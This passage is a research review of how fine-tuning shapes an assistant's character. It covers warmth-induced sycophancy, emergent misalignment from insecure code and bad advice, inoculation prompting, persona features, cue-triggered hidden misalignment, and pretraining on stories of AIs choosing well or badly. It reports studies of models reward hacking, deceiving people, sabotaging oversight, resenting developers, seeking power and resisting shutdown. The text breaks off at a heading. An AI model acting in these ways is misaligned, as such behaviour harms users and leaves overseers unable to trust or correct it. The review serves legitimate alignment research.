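Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made a similar change with fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in real conversations to sound warmer, then trained five models on the results. The instructions, included in their earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), told GPT-4o to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend would and to leave all the facts unchanged. The models were thus learning to speak as if they had a different relationship with the user, although the instructions didn't call for less accurate replies.

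The warm models became less accurate anyway. The original models answered 4–35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the task, and warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The table shows how much the error rate rose in different circumstances.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
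| The question and admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |

A general loss of ability doesn't explain this well. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, apart from the smallest model on one test. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

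A change in how the assistant relates to its users could explain why the effect grew when the user was sad or mistaken. Friends often avoid contradicting each other, especially when one of them is upset. But the models also made more mistakes on plain questions where there was nobody to contradict, so something else must have contributed. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesize that warm language and a reluctance to contradict go together in human writing, and that training a model to produce one also brings out the other.

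Models trained to be warm refused harmful requests about as often as the original models. If warmth training had replaced a general template for dealing with users, refusals might have changed too. This is weak evidence against such a replacement, though, because a good friend would also refuse to help with something obviously harmful.

None of these tests included fictional characters or tasks without a user, so they can't show whether the training changed the assistant's whole character or only its relationship to the person it is helping.

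### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, offers a general explanation of how the effects of this kind of training spread. According to the model, training the assistant to reply y to a message x should make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Somebody who answers a tax question with tender reassurance probably also softens bad news, so training on that answer should make the assistant more likely to soften bad news too.

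Some of the evidence comes from assistants talking as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Developers have no reason to reward such claims, but the claims make sense if the network bases the assistant on the people in its training text.

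There is also evidence from inside the network. Marks and colleagues cite features for sycophancy and sarcasm that are active when people in ordinary text show these traits. When researchers inject these features, the assistant shows the same traits. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis also fit this pattern. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes detected emotional content equally well in base models and their post-trained versions, although post-training rearranged its representation.

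Post-training is still necessary to bring out the character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added material about a desired character from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the desired values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

The selected character may have many gaps. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that post-training leaves the assistant an underspecified fictional character, which the network fills in from many different descriptions of assistants. The character's stance toward users could be just as underspecified. The network might act like a consultant when the user wants a checklist and like someone much less professional when the user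 is in distress, which would fit the drift that Lu and colleagues measured.

### What the persona selection model may miss

Some representations appear only after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which these made up less than 1% of features. The new features often relate to refusals, false information and the markers that separate turns in a chat. A relationship template would affect refusals and corrections, so these features are an obvious place to look for one.

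Models may also learn more new representations in post-training than researchers have found. Marks and colleagues warn that representations inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned from scratch in post-training. Researchers would then mostly find the inherited ones, and the evidence would favour the persona selection model too strongly. Persona vectors have a similar bias because researchers start with a trait that has an ordinary English name, and a stance that exists only between an AI and its users may not have one.

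A stance toward users might even exist without belonging to any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network, trained to keep users engaged, that learns a simple mechanism for switching to whichever character the current user finds most engaging. None of the characters would want to keep the user talking, and a persona vector taken from any of them could miss the tendency completely. Marks and colleagues call this the router view, and are unsure how well it or its alternatives describe today's models.

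The model's most direct prediction about humans in general is that the assistant may resent them for perceived mistreatment. The network may represent the assistant as deserving moral consideration, whether or not it does. If the network also represents humans as having forced the assistant to do menial work, it may represent the assistant as resentful, because people in that position often are. The resentment could be toward the developer or toward humanity as a whole, and might lead the assistant to sabotage its developer.

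Training the assistant to deny that it has moral status might not help, since the network could learn to model the assistant as lying. Marks and colleagues would prefer to train models so that the assistant is genuinely comfortable with its work.

This is a prediction, not a finding. In their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't express resentment toward Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. The pain direction that Tagliabue and colleagues found responds to mistreatment, but it measures harm rather than resentment.

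A group chat could test whether resentment spreads from one person to people in general. One user insults the assistant for several turns, then a second user, who has been polite throughout, asks for help. If the second user gets worse help than they would have without the insults, the assistant's attitude has spread beyond the person who caused it. Researchers could repeat the test with an AI program as the second user to see whether the attitude is specific to humans.

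### Separating a character from a relationship

The persona selection model and the template hypothesis both predict that the assistant's conduct in different settings has a common cause inside the network, and that changing this cause in one setting will change the assistant's conduct in the others. The two are compatible, because post-training could select a character with a settled attitude toward its users.

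The assistant's attitude toward a user could come from its own character or from its relationship with that user. If it comes from the character, the assistant should show it toward everyone, and the attitude should disappear when the network plays a different character. If it comes from the relationship, it should be specific to the user, and some of it might remain when the character changes.

Suppose researchers train an assistant to be curt with users who ask for help with homework, then ask it to write to a landlord on a user's behalf. If training made the assistant's character curt, it would probably be curt with the landlord too. If training changed only its relationship to users, it might be curt with the user and still write the landlord a courteous letter.

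Some results favour the view that the model's stance toward users belongs to the character it plays, not to the assistant's turns in general. When Lu and colleagues asked their models harmful questions directly, the models gave harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. When a prompt first told the models to play a character who would comply, they did so 65% to 89% of the time. A commitment attached to the assistant's turns should have held up better when the character changed. But most harmful requests endanger people other than the user, so these results don't show whether the new character would still look after its user.

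An experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that the model learned something more specific than a general trait such as meanness. The copy of Qwen that had read about exploitative users played a game in which it could send up to $10 to another player, who received triple the amount and could return some of it. A model that had simply become mean would have kept its money whether a person or a device decided how much to return. When the other player's record showed that they usually kept the money, the model sent an average of $0.08. When a random device with the same record made the decision, it sent $7.19, even though a person still received whatever the device didn't return.

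The model also sent less to someone described as a user of AI assistants ($3.70) than to an unspecified person ($7.30) when the other player had a good record. The copy that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60 to each. The two copies expected nearly the same return from the user of AI assistants ($14.90 and $15.20), so expected profit can't easily explain why one sent so much less. These results come closer than any persona vector to showing an attitude toward users as a group.

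The contrast between people and devices was less clear in a second model, OLMo, where the copy that had read about helpful users also sent more to the device. Even the results from Qwen are consistent with the persona selection model, since a character can distrust AI users in particular. Almost any pattern would be consistent with it, because some imaginable character would produce that pattern. A result counts as evidence for the persona selection model only if researchers specified the character, and how it would treat people who aren't its users, before the experiment.

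## What training on harmful behaviour toward users generalizes to

If an assistant's conduct depends on one representation of what it owes its users, fine-tuning it to harm them in one kind of task should make it treat them worse in others. Experiments since 2025 show that harmful behaviour does spread, often far beyond the original task. But the harm isn't limited to users, and some of the training data that causes this spread contains no harm to anyone.

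### Insecure code for unsuspecting users

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary Python code and the assistant gave them code with security flaws and no warning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity, all in reply to prompts unrelated to programming.

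Researchers measure this emergent misalignment by having another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The result depends heavily on the questions. As Nadaf points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 that they had fixed in advance. The rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). These figures cover misaligned answers of every kind, including bad advice and praise for dictators, so they don't measure hostility toward humans in particular.

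### When the user asks for the flawed code

Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code and didn't become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on programming isn't enough to cause the effect. The other learned to write the same flawed code, but for users who had explicitly asked for it and given a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Broad misalignment largely disappeared in that model too.

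The same code can harm or help a user, depending on what the user wanted and knew. If this difference changes what the network learns, then training affects more than the assistant's coding habits. That effect is the best evidence from these experiments that the assistant's relationship to the user matters. But the general machinery account also predicts it, because a network that can follow a novel can distinguish between betraying someone and doing them a favour.

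The contrast was less clear when Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1. The model trained on code with requested flaws gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials for a legitimate purpose. The model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. In GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned with the same classroom wording.

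Nadaf trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found no protective effect of consent in its answers. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on flaws that users had requested, compared with 1.8–5.2% for flaws they hadn't requested. The first training step did show a small difference in the expected direction. On 69% of the groups of test prompts, it pushed the model further toward misaligned answers when the users in the training data were unsuspecting. But this difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets had in common, and a step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed even more directly toward misaligned answers.

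Training a model to do whatever users ask, including harmful things, doesn't make it broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and never refuse on safety grounds. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of problems in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. The broad misalignment that bad advice causes therefore doesn't come from willingness to help with harmful requests or from the loss of safety training.

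### What the same code implies about the assistant

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues would explain the difference by what the code implies about the assistant's character. The user's consent changes that inference because it changes what kind of assistant would be likely to write the code for them. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Kind of assistant | Probability before training | Writes this code for an unsuspecting user | Writes this code for a user who asks for it |
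|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% | 1% | 90% |
| Careless | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 90% |

For an unsuspecting user, the overall probability of the flawed code is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0265

The malicious assistant contributes 0.009 of this, so after one example its probability is

0.009 / 0.0265 ≈ 34%

A second, independent example would raise the probability that the assistant is malicious to 83%. If the user asked for the code, the overall probability of the assistant writing it is 0.896. The malicious assistant again contributes 0.009, so the probability that the assistant is malicious stays at about 1%. A helpful assistant would also have written the code, so the code is almost no evidence of which kind of assistant wrote it.

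Training favours whatever makes the recorded reply more probable, so it pushes a network in a similar direction to this calculation, though the network doesn't carry out the calculation when it learns.

The calculation also shows that flawed code is equally good evidence for a character who resents its users and for one who would harm anybody, so this kind of training data can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose each accounts for half of the malicious assistant's 1% probability. Both write the flawed code 90% of the time, so the probability of each rises from 0.5% to 17%.

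### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* uses this effect to prevent emergent misalignment. Developers train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method in separate papers in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then fine-tuned models on insecure code and other data that causes emergent misalignment, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, these models gave far fewer misaligned answers to general questions,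 though they still wrote insecure code.

An instruction saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error worked well, but a similar one saying only that users often asked for code didn't. Tan and colleagues suggest that a suitable instruction makes the training replies less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. In the invented example, the training loss on the flawed code falls from −ln 0.0265 ≈ 3.6 to −ln 0.896 ≈ 0.1 when somebody asks for it.

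Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on sycophancy, among other problems. They trained a small Gemma model on maths conversations in which the user was always right and the assistant praised them and agreed. Without inoculation, the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Inoculation instructions that described the user's solution as correct mostly reduced this agreement. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly did not reduce agreement with wrong answers. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that agreement and praise can change separately.

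A change in how the model regards its users doesn't easily explain why the "malicious, evil" instruction works. The instruction comes from whoever set up the conversation, so the users in the examples still don't know that their code is flawed. They are betrayed as badly as before, yet the harmful behaviour spreads much less. The assistant's default character seems to matter more than what happened to the user, because the instruction accounts for the behaviour without any change to that default.

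Part of the benefit may come from the model learning to behave badly only when a familiar phrase is present, whatever the phrase means. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes this effect, and in some of its seven sets of experiments, irrelevant instructions also limited the spread of learned behaviour. With bad medical advice, for example, an irrelevant instruction about a chess player partly suppressed emergent misalignment. With insecure code, inoculation no longer reduced emergent misalignment when the experiment used many rewordings of the instruction instead of one. These experiments used weaker models and only one training run per condition, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

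### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that the effects of harmful training can stay hidden until something in the prompt resembles the training data. If the training had damaged a representation that the assistant uses with all its users, we would expect the effects to show in every conversation with a user.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a deliberately poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip. Researchers also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. This model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions, and 25% of the time when a prompt asked it to format its answers as Python text.

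When a narrow cue is present, the model gives harmful advice, endorses extreme views and deceives people, even on subjects unrelated to code or fish. This is strange if the model learned separate habits, which should produce only bad code or bad recipes. It is also strange if the model learned one settled attitude toward users, since a person bored on a fishing trip deserves the same help as a person bored on a road trip. The network seems able to store a broadly bad way of behaving and connect it to a particular context.

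Inoculation can have the same result. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction became misaligned again when given harmless instructions, such as a request to be direct and honest. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best restored such behaviour produced activations closest to those for the inoculation context. Activation similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than text similarity did.

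Dubiński and colleagues also tried conditions closer to ordinary post-training. When they trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself, repeating the inoculation instruction brought back misalignment in 11.6% of its answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment, but neither change eliminated it.

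### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o to find what fine-tuning changes inside the model. They compared how active its features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

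The strongest feature was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active when a user tries to get round the model's safety training by telling it to play a character. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments.

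Here, as with the persona vector for evil, the network already had a way of representing nasty characters, and fine-tuning made the assistant use it. Reasoning models also became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, and some wrote about adopting a "bad boy" persona. This training gives the model only a score, which conveys much less information than a complete reply written by somebody else, so the model must have supplied most of the bad character itself.

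Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering individual features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time. The web pages that most strongly activated these features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

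The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Several of the other nine features in GPT-4o represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering the model toward the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't reduce its accuracy, whereas steering it toward a satire feature did. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misconduct in any fine-tuned model. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to write about wanting control or violating privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. If all these datasets damaged one relationship template in the same way, the models should have misbehaved in more similar ways.

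### A structure that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the relevant part of the network in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model read identical replies after an introduction that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious, so any difference in the activations came from the introduction. Nadaf did this for four subjects, including medicine and code, and reduced each set of differences to four directions. The directions for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

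Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made it give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are among the strongest evidence that one representation is both necessary and sufficient for a change that spreads across topics.

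However, the representation may stand for something other than a relationship, which is a problem for the relationship template. The two introductions differed in how reckless the speaker was, and a reckless person may endanger strangers and themselves as well as customers. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so they may be necessary for bad advice of any kind. All the measurements come from one model of modest size.

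Another experiment suggests that different kinds of harmful training use some of the same weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified important weights using one harmful dataset and deleted them. Fine-tuning the pruned model on a different harmful dataset often caused less emergent misalignment. Deleting random weights didn't have this effect.

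### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice usually makes it misaligned in other areas too. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary of the work, broad and narrow misalignment have distinct directions in the network, and models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning.

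A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose a network already has a direction for "give harmful advice". A broad solution turns it up for every question. A narrow solution also has to detect whether the question is medical and keep the direction off when it isn't. If all the training questions are medical, this extra step doesn't reduce the loss, so training doesn't favour learning it. Tan and colleagues mention another possible reason, that the broad solution may be more stable.

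On this view, adding good answers about other subjects should teach the network where to stop generalizing from the harmful ones. Training on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat had roughly that effect, preventing misalignment in most contexts but leaving it in those that resembled the harmful examples.

Soligo and colleagues also reported that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar directions, which would suggest a common cause. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the datasets. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code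 model's direction from the medical model instead raised that rate to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of training data while keeping its content. For example, in one version a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects their eligibility to donate blood, and in the other a user asks for a program that decides this. On average, presenting the material as code roughly halved the rate of misalignment. This could be because the user asking for a program isn't a worried donor whom the answer could mislead. But the rate also fell for a dataset about tastes in art and music, where neither version misled anyone, so the format must matter for other reasons too.

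In one paper, researchers argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data, not the adoption of an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between the distance and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told the original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation was close to zero on average.

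That average combines very different results, though. In the Olmo model, the correlation was practically the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). The result still counts against the idea that models switch completely to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere. It is compatible with a bad character that appears more readily the more a conversation resembles the training data, a pattern Dubiński and colleagues also observed.

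### Reward hacking in realistic training

Developers don't usually deliberately train assistants to sabotage code, but they may accidentally reward a similar behaviour called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a test without doing the task. For example, if a model has to write a program that sorts any list, but the test uses only one list, the model can write code that just prints that list in sorted order.

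In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack can also cause emergent misalignment. Their models learned to do this during reinforcement learning on the kind of tasks Anthropic uses to train Claude. After safety training, the misalignment no longer appeared in tests that resembled chats, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

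Inoculation reduced the misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic says it has started to use the method in training Claude. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the misalignment also disappeared when MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. The model therefore became worse because of what cheating implied about the sort of assistant that cheats, not because of the cheating itself.

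Reward hacking usually deceives the developer or an automatic grader, and a user may never appear. If training on reward hacking also harms conversations with users, the damage can't have started with a changed view of the user, though the network might represent the developer and the user in similar ways. Safety training also failed to repair behaviour on the agent tasks. It apparently taught the assistant to behave well in chats, whereas repairing a shared representation should have improved its behaviour in other settings too.

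Wang and colleagues found a milder effect. Their model, which had learned to cheat on real programming problems, scored zero on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature also became more active.

### Three explanations compared

Training on harmful behaviour toward users might change the assistant's stance toward humans, give it a generally bad character, or weaken its usual behaviour without replacing it with anything definite. In the last case, the network would draw more freely on all the characters it learned in pre-training, some of whom are unpleasant.

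A changed stance toward humans would explain why consent matters in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and why some answers express contempt for humanity. But it can't explain the cases where the training data harms nobody. Tan and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by training models on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, while popular tastes had no such effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt used the same formatting instruction as those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The model had learned from the biographical details that the assistant was Hitler, and inferred how he would behave.

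The change also affects more than the assistant's turns. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used a coin-flip task in which chat models' predictions for the user's turn normally lean toward harmless tasks. Fine-tuning on bad advice weakened this bias in three models, and two of the three datasets reversed it in Llama-3.1-8B, although none of the training examples concerned what users prefer. This wouldn't happen if fine-tuning had changed only how the assistant treats users. The paper's interpretation is that the assistant's new preferences also affect the text the model predicts for the user.

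Some evidence suggests that misalignment arises because fine-tuning loosens the model's default assistant persona. Fine-tuning weakened the assistant-identity features that Vetter and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment, along with slight incoherence, when they trained GPT-4o on harmless text written by people. Unpopular tastes fit this explanation too, because they are uncharacteristic of an assistant even though they hurt nobody. But if loosening were enough, most fine-tuning would cause some misalignment, and it usually doesn't. Domingues and colleagues compared 12 harmful datasets with versions that paired the same prompts with good answers, and the good versions caused almost no misalignment.

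The idea that the model learns to act as a bad character fits the largest share of the results, including the features for villains, the spread of bad behaviour from harmless facts about Hitler, and the success of inoculation. It also explains why repair is easy. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on correct health advice, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.5% after 35 small steps. This training apparently restored the model's usual behaviour on other subjects too, although hidden cues might still have triggered the old behaviour.

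The character isn't consistent, however. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved badly but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. The latter may have learned a villain character that lies about being good, or they may have learned harmful behaviour without changing how they represent the assistant.

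The effect of harmful material also depends on how the model encounters it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used no fine-tuning and placed the same harmful answers in a prompt either as examples of how to respond or as evidence from a third party. Reading the answers makes a model broadly misaligned only if the prompt presents them as something to continue, so the effect again depends on who the assistant is supposed to be.

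Together, these experiments suggest that the training changes the assistant's character in a way that depends on context, and somewhat weakens its usual behaviour. A worse stance toward users could be part of that change, since bad characters often treat people badly, but all the results can be explained without a separate representation of that stance.

### Who gets hurt

The most direct way to tell whether a model has learned a bad relationship with users or a bad character in general would be to change only who is harmed. None of these experiments does that. Insecure code and bad medical advice hurt the user, reward hacking cheats whoever set the task, and unpopular tastes hurt nobody, but the datasets also differ in subject, format and how strongly they affect the model.

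The tests don't distinguish answers by who would be harmed either. Of the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used, 20 concern health, dangerous activities or vulnerable users, where a bad answer could directly injure the person asking. Another seven invite unethical advice, which would mostly harm other people, and only three ask for the model's opinion of humans. A single score combines them all. Wang and colleagues also break down the results by type of misconduct, which is more informative but doesn't make this distinction.

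Domingues and colleagues separate types of misconduct further with EMERGE, a benchmark with about 400 test items for each of eight behaviours, including hostility toward humans, deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It excludes questions on the same subject as the training data and checks whether models have lost ability. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed, so the overall rate is a poor guide to whether a model's attitude toward people has changed. But the eight categories don't identify the target of the behaviour, and deception, for instance, could be aimed at anyone.

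A better experiment would keep the flawed code and change whom it harms. Researchers would train one model to give the code to unsuspecting users, another to give it to users who say they want to plant it in a stranger's software, and a third to give it to users who want to corrupt another AI agent's records. They would then measure how each model treats users, strangers and AI partners in unrelated tasks. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

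| Victim of the flawed code | Changed stance toward users | Bad character | Loosened default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Worse treatment of users, little change toward others | Worse treatment of everyone | Slightly worse treatment of everyone |
| A stranger, at the user's request | Little change toward users | Worse treatment of everyone, though perhaps less so of users | Slightly worse treatment of everyone |
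| Another AI, at the user's request | Little change toward users | Worse treatment of everyone, if the network represents harming an AI as cruel | Slightly worse treatment of everyone |

OpenAI's helpful-only model roughly matches the second row because it would help users at other people's expense. It didn't become broadly misaligned, but one of its few faults was suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, which isn't loyal to them. It also differs from the ordinary model in too many ways to substitute for the experiment.

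The three datasets would have to be about equally improbable under the original model. Otherwise the most unusual one might weaken the assistant's usual behaviour more than the others, and researchers could mistake the difference for an effect of who was harmed.

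## What training on written statements about AIs and people changes

Most experiments on emergent misalignment train a model on examples of behavior. Models can also be trained on text that describes how assistants behave. For example, a model trained on statements that assistants admit their mistakes might then admit its own in conversations where nobody has raised the subject. This would be out-of-context generalization, which means acting on information learned in training that is absent from the current prompt.

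This kind of description isn't tied to any one task. If it changes the assistant's behavior in many tasks, it has probably changed something those tasks share.

### The Pangolin experiment

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots with one habit each. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on descriptions of these chatbots, but not on examples of their replies. Then they asked GPT-3 questions, with only a chatbot's name to indicate how it should reply.

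To answer in German, the model has to store the fact about Pangolin and retrieve it when the name appears in an unfamiliar kind of prompt. It then has to apply the fact to the reply it is writing, rather than just mention or ignore it. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them.

Repeating each description wasn't enough. After training on 300 copies of each, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference Berglund and colleagues attribute to noise in the scoring. Training on 300 different wordings instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. Examples of other chatbots at work also helped, but only when combined with the rewordings. Larger models did better.

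Combining two facts was harder. In one version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to connect "Latent released Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The best model scored 9%.

A further experiment used reinforcement learning on a small Llama model. The prompt asked for a film review and didn't mention German, but the reward was

reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the reply is in German

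A model that wasn't trained on descriptions of the chatbot Pangolin never discovered the bonus for replying in German. A model that was trained on them was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. It then tended to use German even when the prompt named other chatbots, so a behaviour described for one character had spread to the others. A behaviour that an assistant shows everywhere may likewise have started as a description of something much narrower.

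### Adding text about AIs to pre-training

GPT-3 learned about the chatbots from a small, artificial dataset. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AIs also have an effect when they make up a small part of ordinary pre-training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

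Two of the models were trained with added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of the training text. These included research papers, news articles and science fiction, and each described an AI facing a high-stakes choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to itself or to its developers. In one model's documents the AIs chose well, and in the other's they chose badly. A third model had no added documents, and a fourth had most of the text about AI filtered out of its training data.

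The test questions put the model itself in such situations and offered it two options. The bad option would usually help the AI gain resources or avoid being shut down. The table shows how often models chose the bad option. Models in the "at the end" rows were trained on the synthetic documents only during the final billion tokens of pre-training, half of which were synthetic.

| Text about AIs | Base model | After post-training |
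|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 9.4% |

Post-training consisted of about two million example conversations followed by training on preferred answers. The figures after post-training come from tests whose system prompt called the model helpful, honest and harmless. Training on text about good AIs had a large, lasting effect. The finished model was also better than the unchanged one when it had seen text about bad AIs throughout pre-training, possibly because post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it.

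The documents were written to match these questions, with an average of about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad ones per question. But the models learned more than a set of answers to them. The good documents worked about as well on 1,503 other questions that had no matching documents, where they lowered the rate in base models from 40% to 6%.

There is less evidence of a change outside such dilemmas. The models scored much the same on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. Base models trained on text about good AIs scored lower for psychopathy and for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people, but post-training removed most of the differences between models.

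The questions are also weak evidence of how the models treat users. They cover power-seeking, deception, hiding abilities, protecting goals from change, and sycophancy, and only sycophancy is clearly about the user.

Tice and colleagues also came closer to describing a relationship by rewriting public-domain fiction to include friendly AIs. They gave Huckleberry Finn, for example, a happy and steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the model's choices much less than the targeted documents did, possibly because many of a novel's words describe plot and scenery. But the test was about high-stakes dilemmas, and reading about steadfast companions might make a model a better companion without making it less inclined to seek power.

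### Why the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment

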